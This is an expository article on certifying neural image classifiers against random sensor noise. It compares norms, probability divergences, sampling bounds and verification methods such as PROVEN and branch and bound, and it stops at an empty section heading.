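# Certified robustness of neural classifiers to sensor noise, and the choice of distance measure

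## Sensor noise, classifiers and what a certificate promises

A neural classifier is a trained network that takes a sensor reading, such as a camera image or a sound recording, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "worn bearing". Every reading contains noise, and a small change in a reading can change the label, so good accuracy on test data is not enough to show that the classifier is safe. Certified robustness is the field that tries to supply the missing evidence with proofs. A certificate is a proof, for one trained network and usually for one reading, that noise within a stated limit either leaves the label unchanged or changes it only rarely.

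Stating the limit requires a measure of distance, and most certificates use Euclidean length. This choice comes from research on attackers who deliberately alter an input. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, observe that most certification methods address such worst-case inputs, although random noise often models reality better.

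Take a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels. It reaches the classifier as 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and several things push those numbers away from what an ideal camera would record:

- Photon noise: light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a pixel's count fluctuates even when the scene stands still.
- Thermal noise: heat frees electrons inside the chip, and the pixel counts them as if light had freed them.
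- Quantization: the converter rounds a continuous voltage to a whole grey level, with an error of up to half a level either way.
- Dead and hot pixels: a dead pixel ignores the light, and a hot one reads far too bright.
- Gain and offset drift: the camera's sensitivity, or the level it treats as black, moves away from its calibrated value.
- Correlated noise: one disturbance in the electronics hits many pixels together, for instance a whole row.

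Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, distinguish sensor noise that changes with every frame from noise that does not. Photon noise varies between frames, whereas differences in sensitivity between pixels, typically 1 to 2%, form a fixed pattern. Averaging a hundred frames cuts photon noise to a tenth but leaves a hot pixel as bright as before. The fixed pattern does change over years. According to *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* (2019), hot pixels accumulate as a camera ages, at a rate roughly proportional to the inverse cube of pixel size.

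Correlation between pixels causes more trouble for the mathematics. The European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, EMVA (2021), assumes in its linear version that the frame-to-frame noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in all others. The linear version therefore excludes cameras that denoise, sharpen or debayer their images (debayering uses neighbouring pixels to fill in the colours that each pixel did not measure). An ordinary colour photograph has usually gone through all three. Raw frames can also have correlated noise. The low-light noise model in Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, includes a random value shared by every pixel in a row and an error in the black level that shifts the whole image. The black-level error varies with temperature and exposure time, and it becomes a visible colour cast in the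 dark, where software multiplies the signal by 100 or 200. A certificate based on independent Gaussian noise in each pixel therefore relies on an approximation that is sometimes poor.

### Scores, margins and norms

Inside the classifier, the network computes a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score wins. Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of label $i$ on reading $x$, and $i^*$ for the winning label on the undisturbed reading. The margin against a rival label $i$ is

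$$g_i(x) = f_{i^*}(x) - f_i(x).$$

If "pedestrian" scores 4.1 and "cyclist" 3.2, the margin is 0.9. A disturbance $\delta$ changes the label when it pushes some margin below zero. Certification means showing that this cannot happen, or that it rarely does.

The size of $\delta$ depends on the norm, the rule that turns 150,528 separate errors into one length. Three norms recur in this literature:

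$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. A hot pixel that raises a single number by 200 grey levels has length 200 in all three norms. A black-level error that raises every number by 1 has length 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, about 388 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 150,528 in the $\ell_1$ norm. Which disturbance is larger therefore depends on the norm, since the hot pixel is 200 times larger in $\ell_\infty$ but about 750 times smaller in $\ell_1$.

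Sensor noise comes from the device, and the designer has to measure and accept it. Where it is Gaussian, $\tau$ denotes its standard deviation per coordinate. Certificates also involve smoothing noise, which the designer adds in software and which has standard deviation $\sigma$. Randomized smoothing makes many noisy copies of a reading, runs the trained network (the base classifier) on each, and returns the most frequent label. The vote share of a label is the probability that the base classifier gives that label under the smoothing noise. The designer chooses the distribution of the smoothing noise and so knows it exactly, but nobody knows the distribution of the sensor noise as precisely. A theorem about $\sigma$ does not automatically apply to $\tau$, even when both kinds of noise are Gaussian.

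### Three promises

Papers use the word "robust" for at least three different guarantees. Let $c(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to reading $x$.

A norm-ball guarantee covers every disturbance up to a given length, however unlikely:

$$c(x+\delta) = c(x) \quad \text{for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le r.$$

The readings within distance $r$ of $x$ form the norm ball, and $r$ is the certified radius. The guarantee is deterministic and covers every reading in the ball, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the network and searches the ball for a reading that changes the network's output.

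A noise-law guarantee starts from a stated probability distribution $P$ for the noise and limits the failure probability:

$$\Pr_{\delta \sim P}\left[\,c(x+\delta) \ne c(x)\,\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

Bad readings may exist, even close to $x$, provided the noise rarely lands on them.

A changed-law guarantee allows for the noise law itself being wrong. It fixes a divergence $D$, a measure of how different two distributions are, and promises that

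$$\Pr_{\delta \sim Q}\left[\,c(x+\delta) \ne c(x)\,\right] \le \varepsilon' \quad \text{for all } Q \text{ with } D(P,Q) \le \rho.$$

A certificate can instead bound a vote share or an error rate over a whole population of inputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) bounds the worst average loss over all distributions within a given distance of the training distribution. The method needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

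If a classifier is certified to label every point in a norm ball around $x$ correctly, its probability of failure under random sensor noise is at most the probability that the noise falls outside the ball. The usefulness of this bound depends on how much of the noise distribution lies inside the ball. A low failure probability does not, however, imply a large certified radius. If a small region of wrongly labelled points lies next to $x$, the classifier may fail only once in a billion noise draws and still have a certified radius of almost zero.

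The guarantee an engineer should want depends partly on the application. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that ruling out every bad input is neither feasible nor necessary for a self-driving car with imperfect sensors, as long as the chance of meeting a bad input is low enough. They also imagine a network for medical images that satisfies a worst-case guarantee on 80% of its test images, while random noise from the scanner often fools it on the remaining 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random disturbances overall, even with far fewer worst-case guarantees. The numbers are invented, but the criticism of worst-case scoring is sound, because an image counts as a failure whether one disturbance in a million fools the network or one in two.

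A weakness of the noise-law guarantee is that most versions, including Anderson and Sojoudi's, assume the undisturbed reading $x$ is known. That is true in a laboratory, but on the road the classifier receives only $x+\delta$. A norm-ball guarantee handles this better because distance is symmetric, so the ball can be centred on the noisy reading. If the classifier gives every point in that ball the same label and the clean reading lies inside it, the two readings have the same label.

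None of the three formulas includes the correct label. Wang and colleagues point out that a network that always makes the same wrong prediction passes any test that only checks whether the predicted label changed.

### Distances between noise laws

A guarantee that holds when the noise distribution changes needs a divergence to measure the change, and the choice of divergence matters as much as the choice of norm. A pixel with two possible readings can show how divergences differ. In a dark part of the scene, the pixel reads 10 when it works and 50 when it misfires. It misfires 10% of the time in a new camera, so $P = (0.9,\ 0.1)$, and 20% of the time in an aged camera, so $Q = (0.8,\ 0.2)$. The formulas below follow *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), with natural logarithms.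 For continuous readings, integrals over densities replace the sums.

| Measure | Formula | $D(P,Q)$ | $D(Q,P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum_i \lvert p_i-q_i\rvert$ | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$ | 0.0367 | 0.0444 |
| Rényi, order $\alpha$ (here 2) | $\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}q_i^{1-\alpha}$ | 0.0606 | 0.1054 |
| Squared Hellinger | $1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$ | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
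| Chi-squared | $\sum_i \frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{q_i}$ | 0.0625 | 0.1111 |
| Wasserstein | smallest possible mean of $\lvert X-Y\rvert$, with $X\sim P$, $Y\sim Q$ | 4 grey levels | 4 grey levels |

Total variation is the easiest distance to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. If a classifier fails 3% of the time under $P$ and the total variation distance is 0.1, the classifier fails at most 13% of the time under $Q$.

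The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is not symmetric, as the table shows, and it can be infinite. If an aged camera produces a reading that the new camera never produced, its divergence from the new camera is infinite, even if that reading occurs only once a year. The total variation distance between the two cameras would increase only slightly.

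Rényi divergence is a family of divergences indexed by an order $\alpha$. As the order rises, outcomes where the first distribution exceeds the second by the largest factor count for more, so the divergence never decreases. Its limit at order 1 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Order ½ equals $-2\ln(1-H^2)$, where $H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance. Order 2 equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, which matches the table, since $\ln 1.0625 = 0.0606$. Conventions differ between sources, which can cause errors in calculations. Gibbs and Su's squared Hellinger distance is twice the one in the table, which runs from 0 to 1, and van Erven and Harremoës's total variation is twice the usual one.

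Wasserstein distance is the only one of the six that depends on the values of the readings. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Here 10% of the probability moves 40 grey levels, so the distance is 0.1 × 40 = 4. If the misfiring pixel read 250 instead of 50, the distance would be 24, and the other five numbers would not change. This sensitivity to size is attractive for sensors, where an error of two hundred grey levels is a different problem from an error of two.

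When the pixels in a frame are independent, their Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergences add, and their values of $1-H^2$ multiply. A hundred independent pixels like the one above give a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 3.67 and a squared Hellinger distance of 0.64. For 150,528 such pixels, the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeds 5,500. A change that looks trivial in one pixel can therefore be very large over the whole frame. Row noise and debayering make pixels dependent, so the divergences no longer simply add.

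All this would be of little use to certificates without the data-processing inequality. Pass two distributions through the same function, and their divergence cannot increase. If $X$ is the reading and $Y$ the label, then

$$D(P_Y, Q_Y) \le D(P_X, Q_X).$$

Van Erven and Harremoës prove the data-processing inequality for Rényi divergences of every order from zero up, which includes Kullback-Leibler; it also holds for total variation, squared Hellinger and chi-squared. For example, suppose a classifier receives two independent readings of the pixel and raises an alarm only when both are 50. The alarm probability is 1% for the new camera and 4% for the aged one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two cameras' distributions is 0.0734 for the pair of readings but only 0.0166 for the label, because the classifier discards most of the information that distinguishes the cameras. If it instead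 raises the alarm when either reading is 50, the probabilities become 19% and 36%, and the label keeps much more of the divergence, 0.0694. The total variation distance is then 0.17 for both the pair of readings and the label.

Certificates use this argument in reverse. Suppose a classifier fails 1% of the time under $P$, and the distribution of the readings then changes by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 0.0166. The classifier fails at most 4% of the time under the new distribution, because a higher rate would require the labels to diverge more than the readings do, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it applies to networks of any size.

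Applying a function to sensor readings can increase the Wasserstein distance between their distributions. Multiplying every reading by ten, for example, also multiplies the distance by ten. A classifier can increase it by a much larger factor, because changing a reading by a fraction of a grey level can change the label. Wasserstein certificates therefore need an extra limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

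### From counts to a guaranteed probability

The 1% in that example has to be estimated, because nobody can compute a failure probability or a vote share exactly for a large network. The usual method is to draw the noise many times and count the outcomes. An observed share near 0% or 100% can be misleading. If all 1,000 draws give the same label, the observed share is 100%, but a true share of 99.9% would produce the same result more than a third of the time.

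The standard remedy is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It considers every candidate value $p$ for the true share and discards those under which a count as high as the observed one would be too rare. With $k$ draws out of $n$ giving the label, and a tolerated error $\alpha$, the lower bound is

$$p_L = \min\left\{\,p : \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \ge \alpha \right\}.$$

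The sum is the probability of at least $k$ successes in $n$ independent draws. In practice, software computes $p_L$ as the $\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the two-sided version, which splits $\alpha$ between a lower and an upper limit. A certificate that needs only a lower limit can use all of $\alpha$ for that limit.

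When every draw gets the same label, the formula simplifies to $p_L = \alpha^{1/n}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the guaranteed share is 99.31% for 1,000 draws and 99.993% for 100,000. If 10 of 1,000 draws get a different label, the guaranteed share falls to about 97.6%.

The method is suitable for proofs because its error rate never exceeds $\alpha$, whatever the true share and however small the sample. The familiar normal approximation lacks this property. It fails worst after a perfect run, when its interval has zero width, which is also when certificates most need a reliable bound. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason. However, an exact bound is cautious and needs more draws than an approximate one to reach the same figure.

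A sampled certificate therefore includes two percentages. "With 99.9% confidence, the failure probability is at most 1%" means that future noise will change the label at most once in a hundred readings, unless the draws behind the certificate were unlucky, which happens at most once in a thousand certificates. More draws can raise the confidence level, but they don't make the network fail less often.

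The bound also assumes independent draws from the noise distribution. Smoothing noise from a good random number generator meets this condition, but frames from a real camera meet it only in part, because they all share the same hot pixels and pattern of sensitivities. A thousand frames from one camera contain a thousand draws of photon noise but only one draw of the fixed pattern, so the bound applies to that camera in its present state, not to other cameras of the same model.

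## Small image networks under a known noise law: bounds from the weights and from samples

A noise-law guarantee is easiest to obtain for a small network, one clean image and noise with a known distribution. Much of the research uses small images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels (784 coordinates), and CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of ten kinds of object (3,072 coordinates each). Researchers can bound the failure probability by calculating with the network's weights, or by drawing the noise many times and counting label changes. On one MNIST network, the noise level certified by counting was 44 times the level certified by calculation, mostly because of a single step in the calculation.

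### A linear lower bound on the margin

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate with the weights. They start from worst-case certification, where programs such as CROWN work out, layer by layer, which values each neuron can take. Let $x_0$ be the clean image and $r$ the radius of an $\ell_\infty$ ball around it. For every reading $x$ in that ball, CROWN encloses the margin $g(x)$ against one rival label between two linear functions:

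$$a\cdot x + b \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; a'\cdot x + b'.$$

The margin is positive wherever the lower function is positive. At the clean image, the lower function has the value $\mu = a\cdot x_0 + b$. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to $r$ can reduce this value by at most $r\|a\|_1$. The worst-case certificate is therefore the condition $\mu > r\|a\|_1$, which guarantees that the attacker cannot change the label.

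PROVEN replaces the attacker with a random disturbance $\delta$ and bounds the probability that the lower function falls to zero or below. This is a much easier problem than the original one, because $a\cdot\delta$ is only a weighted sum of pixel errors. If the errors are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the sum is Gaussian as well, which leads to

$$\Pr[g \le 0] \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{a\,\Sigma\,a^{\top}}}\right),$$

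where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The pixels may be correlated, provided $\Sigma$ describes the correlation correctly. If the errors are instead independent, symmetric about zero and never larger than $r$, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound for sums of bounded random terms) gives

$$\Pr[g \le 0] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2r^2\|a\|_2^2}\right).$$

Each formula covers one rival label. A digit has nine rivals, and in the worst case their failure probabilities add up, so nine bounds of 0.0001 guarantee an overall failure probability of at most 0.0009.

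Suppose the lower function equals 1 at the clean image and its 784 weights all have size 0.01. An attacker who shifts every pixel by $r$ in the harmful direction removes $7.84\,r$ from the margin, so the worst-case tolerance is $1/7.84 = 0.128$. Random errors mostly cancel. The Euclidean length of the weights is $0.01 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.28$, and a failure probability of 0.0001 allows

$$r = \frac{1}{0.28\,\sqrt{2\ln 10{,}000}} = 0.83.$$

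That is 6.5 times the worst-case tolerance. On a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise of this size can turn a nearly black pixel nearly white. For independent Gaussian noise, the standard deviation can be as large as $\tau = 0.96$ at the same failure probability.

Hoeffding's inequality is still conservative here because it must also hold for noise that takes only the values $-r$ and $+r$, which has a standard deviation $\sqrt{3}$ times that of uniform noise on the same interval. For uniform noise, a normal approximation puts the actual limit at about 1.66, twice the certified one.

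### Why real networks gained so little

Weng and colleagues' own results, which are averages over ten images for bounded independent noise, are far below a factor of 6.5. All the networks in this selection use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at failure probability 0.0001 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% |
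| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% |

Weng and colleagues describe the probabilistic radii as holding with 99.99% "confidence", which here means one minus the failure probability, since the calculation involves no sampling. In 2018 the method was attractive because this gain required almost no more computing time than the worst-case certificate. The radii are now mainly of historical interest. The last radius, 0.00209, is about half a grey level on a 0 to 255 scale, which is as much error as rounding alone can cause.

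The worked example kept $\mu$ and $a$ fixed while $r$ grew. In a real network both change with $r$, because CROWN has to replace each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input $y$ can lie anywhere between $l$ and $u$. If both limits have the same sign, the ReLU is already linear on that range and nothing is lost. If $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, the upper line runs from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, and at $y = 0$ it is too high by

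$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}.$$

The error is 0.5 when the range is −1 to 1, and it doubles to 1 when the range is −2 to 2. A larger ball widens the ranges and leaves more neurons with an undecided sign. The errors also widen the ranges in the next layer, so they compound with depth. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a successor to CROWN, notes that the linear approximations tighten as the region shrinks. As $r$ grows, $\mu$ falls further below the true margin at the clean image. Once $\mu$ reaches zero, the formulas give no guarantee, even for benign noise.

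A comparison by Anderson and Sojoudi shows how much this effect dominates on a deep network. With $\mu$ and $a$ fixed, raising the accepted failure probability from 0.001 to 0.25 should, by Hoeffding's formula, multiply the radius by $\sqrt{\ln 1000/\ln 4} = 2.23$. When they ran PROVEN on a linear classifier with 50 inputs, where the linear bounds are exact, the radius grew by this factor, from 0.2244 to 0.5008. On a ReLU network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, it grew only from 0.01289 to 0.01292. The deep network's radius is essentially the point where the lower bound collapses, so the noise law has almost no influence on it.

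### Gaussian noise leaves the ball

The Gaussian formula also has a gap, because CROWN's linear functions enclose the margin only inside the ball and Gaussian noise is unbounded. Some draws therefore land outside the ball, where the lower function may exceed the true margin. To address this, Weng and colleagues limit the noise so that 99.7% of it lies inside the ball, which they call the 3-sigma rule. In their experiments, no pixel's standard deviation exceeds a third of the ball's half-width.

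For a single pixel, three standard deviations cover 99.7% of draws. But a draw is inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball only if all 784 pixels are inside their intervals at once. If the pixels are independent and $\tau$ is exactly a third of the half-width, that happens with probability $0.9973^{784}$, or about 12%. The linear bound does not apply to the other 88% of draws, so a claim of 99.99% does not follow. The paper's Gaussian formula has an approximation sign, so it is not presented as exact. The radii in the table above are unaffected, since bounded noise never leaves the ball.

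The repair is to add the missing term:

$$\Pr[g \le 0] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{noise leaves the ball}] + \Pr[a\cdot X + b \le 0].$$

The ball's half-width must be about 5.4 standard deviations, instead of 3, to keep the first term below 0.00005 for 784 independent pixels, and about 6.3 for the 150,528 coordinates of a colour photograph. The increase is modest, but the wider ball loosens the linear bounds.

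Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, work through this calculation in full for the network DeepGOF-1. Its input is a 6 by 6 map that shows where a statistical model of patients' risk disagrees with the data, and a high score means the model fits poorly. They want to prove that a misfit of a given strength pushes the score over a threshold at least 95% of the time when Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 disturbs each of the 36 cells.

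Ebrahim and colleagues run CROWN without restricting the noise to a ball. Each bound that CROWN computes for a neuron is a linear function of the noise, so the bound is Gaussian with a known standard deviation. They take the neuron's range to be everything within 4.47 of these standard deviations. Each side of a range then fails with a probability of about 3.9 in a million. The network has 3,200 units that need a range, with two sides each, so the chance that any range fails is at most $6{,}400 \times 3.9 \times 10^{-6}$, or 2.5%. This is half the allowed failure probability, and the other half covers the Gaussian tail of the final lower bound. In another proof, they use balls of Euclidean radius 8.74 and count the 0.0001 probability that 36-dimensional Gaussian noise falls outside toward the failure probability.

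At least one range failed in 0.35% of 200,000 simulated draws, compared with the 2.5% allowed. The allowance is therefore safe, but it doesn't tighten the linear bounds. Even a sharper version, which allots failure probability only to the ranges that can affect the final bound, proves the 95% only for studies with 19 to 52 times as many patients as simulation shows are necessary. More than 2,000 of the 3,200 units have undecided signs at the relevant misfit strengths. A certificate based on sampling the same network's output came within 3% of the true number of patients required.

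### Counting label changes

Anderson and Sojoudi's own certificate also uses samples. They draw $N$ noisy copies of the clean image, compute the margin for each and keep the smallest. If it is not negative, and

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+1\right),$$

then the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$ with a confidence level of $1-\alpha$. The weights, the depth and the width of the network do not appear in the condition. Nor does the form of the noise law, which only has to be something one can draw from.

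The sample size comes from a general theorem in control theory. The Clopper-Pearson bound requires fewer draws when every draw passes. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, the theorem requires 25,026 draws and Clopper-Pearson requires 11,508.

Their MNIST experiment used noise uniform over an $\ell_\infty$ ball and measured the largest radius that each method could certify with a failure probability of at most 0.001. For the network with two layers of 20 neurons, PROVEN certified 0.049 and sampling certified 0.350. For four layers of 1,024, the radii were 0.013 and 0.569. PROVEN's radius shrinks quickly as layers are added to the wide network, while the sampled radius stays around 0.6. On the linear classifiers, sampling certified a radius only about 1.6 times as large as PROVEN's, which is roughly what the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality for uniform noise would explain.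 On the four-layer network the ratio is 44, and the rest of that gap comes from the linear bounds.

The experiment's search tries many radii and draws fresh noise for each, so the certificate for the final radius should account for every test. With $\alpha = 0.00001$ and 15 tests, the confidence level is still at least 99.985%, so the correction makes little difference here, but it would matter at 95%. The experiment also checks only one randomly chosen rival label per image. Counting every change from the original label would cover all nine rivals without extra draws.

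The certified probabilities are also pessimistic. At the radii that Anderson and Sojoudi certified for a failure probability of 0.25, the actual failure rates were between 0.1% and 0.3% in a check with more than 48,000 draws. The gap arises because the test at this level requires 101 draws without a failure, and a radius where the network failed a quarter of the time would almost never pass.

If $n$ noise draws produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about $6.9/n$ at a confidence level of 99.9%, since $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Ten thousand draws without a failure give a bound of about 0.0007. A bound of one in a million requires about 6.9 million draws without a failure for each image. Even a failure probability of one in a million may be too high for a camera, which records 2.6 million frames a day at 30 frames a second.

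Here, calculating from the weights has an advantage, at least in theory. In the worked example, Gaussian noise with $\tau = 0.96$ gave a failure probability of 0.0001. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.51 lowers it to one in a trillion. The calculation needs no draws to show this, while sampling would need 6.9 trillion.

### Estimating very rare failures

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate very small probabilities with far fewer evaluations by breaking a rare event into a sequence of fairly common ones. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, uses a score $s(x)$, the margin by which the strongest rival label beats the original one. The label changes when $s$ reaches zero.

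1. Draw 10,000 noisy images and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy at random 1,000 times, rejecting any move that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat with a higher level until the level reaches zero.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If 10% survive each of eight rounds, the estimate is $0.1^8$, or one in a hundred million.

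Webb and colleagues tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had checked 500 properties of this network and found that 172 could fail. Plain sampling, with ten billion draws per property, found no failure for eight of the 172, while splitting found a failure for every one. A typical run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. The method also ran on a network with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 categories). Its estimates there agreed with those from plain sampling whenever plain sampling could produce one.

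Sampling can also measure robustness at noise levels that a worst-case verifier cannot handle. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network during training meant to protect it against disturbances of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to disturbances of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. The verifier could not have detected this decline because it ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3.

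Splitting produces an estimate, not a certificate. Any failure it finds is real, and anyone can check it by running the network on that image, but finding no failures does not prove that none exist. The moved copies are not independent draws, so the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to them. They can also cluster in one region of high scores and miss a small region of failures elsewhere. An engineer might sensibly use splitting to search for problems and plain sampling for the figure that goes into a safety case.

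### Splitting the problem until the bounds are tight

Linear bounds are loose over a large region but tight over a small one, so branch and bound cuts the region into pieces. It bounds each piece separately, adds up the probabilities, and cuts again wherever the bounds are still too far apart.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, cut up the space of inputs. Each piece is a box, and for independent Gaussian noise the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which a computer can evaluate directly. (For correlated noise they first rotate the coordinates.) CROWN then tries to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If $S$ is the total probability of the safe boxes and $U$ that of the unsafe ones, then

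$$S \;\le\; \Pr[\text{safe}] \;\le\; 1-U.$$

At each step, the algorithm picks the undecided box with the highest probability. It samples points there, concentrates on those near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree whose cuts follow that boundary. It uses the samples only to choose where to cut, so an unlucky draw slows the algorithm but can't invalidate the result.

Because the Gaussian is unbounded, Li and colleagues start from a bounded region that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. They count the remainder as neither safe nor unsafe, so it widens the interval by at most 0.00001 and the bounds stay valid. This is neater than the 3-sigma rule. The method runs up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound on benchmarks that include a rocket-landing controller and ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. It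 is infeasible for images, because cutting each of 784 coordinates once already makes $2^{784}$ boxes.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead. It takes a ReLU whose input has an undecided sign and creates one branch where the input is negative and one where it is not. Within each branch that ReLU is exactly linear, so it adds no error. The bound for a branch is the probability that several linear inequalities all hold, one for the margin and one for each neuron already split. Once no undecided neurons remain, the bounds are exact. A network has finitely many neurons, so the procedure always ends, although the number of branches can double with every split.

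Wang and Tsiotras compared their method with PROVEN and an earlier verifier that splits the input space. Each program had two minutes per problem to decide whether the failure probability was at most 5%. The percentages show the share of problems each program decided. The last column gives the result for the better of Wang and Tsiotras's two versions.

| Network | PROVEN | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
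|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting inputs works better for networks with five inputs, and splitting neurons works better for image networks. The noise in these tests was very weak. For MNIST, Wang and Tsiotras chose the noise so that 99.7% of it fell in a ball of radius 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about a sixth of a grey level for a Euclidean ball, or about one grey level for an $\ell_\infty$ ball.

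They also cut off the Gaussian at the edge of that ball, which omits 0.3% of its probability. Counting that as failure raises a certified failure probability of 5% to at most 5.3%, a small change. If the target were 0.0001, the omitted probability alone would exceed it, so the certificate could not guarantee the target.

A harder objection is that the method may gain little over running the network on random noise samples and counting failures. Computing the exact probabilities that the linear inequalities hold takes too long in high dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate them by random sampling and report a confidence level above 99.99% for nearly all problems. But 180 random draws through the network itself, with no failures, would establish a failure probability below 5% at the same confidence level in a fraction of a second. Networks that fail almost 5% of the time would need more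 draws, though still not many. For image networks, branch and bound would be worth the computation when failures are too rare to estimate by sampling, but these experiments did not test such cases.

### What each method has to assume

| Method | Weights needed? | Noise law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds (Weng and colleagues) | Yes | Gaussian, or independent and bounded | Proof, often very loose |
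| Splitting inputs (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Gaussian with known covariance | Proof, for a handful of inputs |
| Splitting neurons (Wang and Tsiotras) | Yes | Known density | Bounds, in practice with a confidence level |
| Counting (Anderson and Sojoudi) | No | Any law one can draw from | Proof with a confidence level |
| Multi-level splitting (Webb and colleagues) | No | Known density | Estimate |

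For a sensor, the third column probably matters most. Counting can use recorded noise, so a laboratory can photograph a dark scene thousands of times and add those frames to a clean image without needing a formula for the noise. A real pixel cannot go below black or above white, so the noise on a dark pixel is lopsided, which breaks the symmetry that PROVEN assumes for bounded noise. To account for this, a sampling program only has to clip each noisy image before it runs the network.

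All five methods examine one clean input, or one distribution around it, at a time, so certifying every image in a test set would not cover new images. Proving a failure probability of at most one in a million for each of MNIST's 10,000 test images, at 99.9% confidence per image, would take 69 billion draws. Up to ten of those certificates could still be expected to be wrong.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, consider a whole data set. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs, measure the network's average squared error, and repeat this many times to estimate the limit that the error stays below 95% of the time. For classifiers they use the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct label and runs from 0 to 1. On 1,000 MNIST images, their network had a Brier score of 0.0137 without noise.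 The estimated limit reached twice that score at a noise level of 0.15, in units of each pixel's standard deviation, when they added noise to every pixel, and at 0.46 when they added noise to each pixel with a probability of one in four.

An average like this cannot replace a certificate for a single image. If a score of 0.0137 doubles, the network could be slightly less certain on all 1,000 images, or it could now be completely wrong on about 14 of them. The scaling is also a poor model of a camera. A corner pixel that is black in every MNIST image has a standard deviation of zero, so it receives no noise, but a real camera's electronics disturb dark pixels too. The scaling makes more sense for the tables of medical measurements that Levene and Harris also study.

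Error in the assumed noise law limits how small a certified failure probability can usefully be. Suppose the total variation distance between the assumed noise and the camera's actual noise is 0.001, perhaps because one frame in a thousand contains a fault that nobody modelled. A certified failure probability of one in a million then guarantees only that the failure probability on the real device is at most 0.001001. More draws or tighter linear bounds cannot bring this guarantee below 0.001.

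## An ImageNet classifier and the Euclidean certificate

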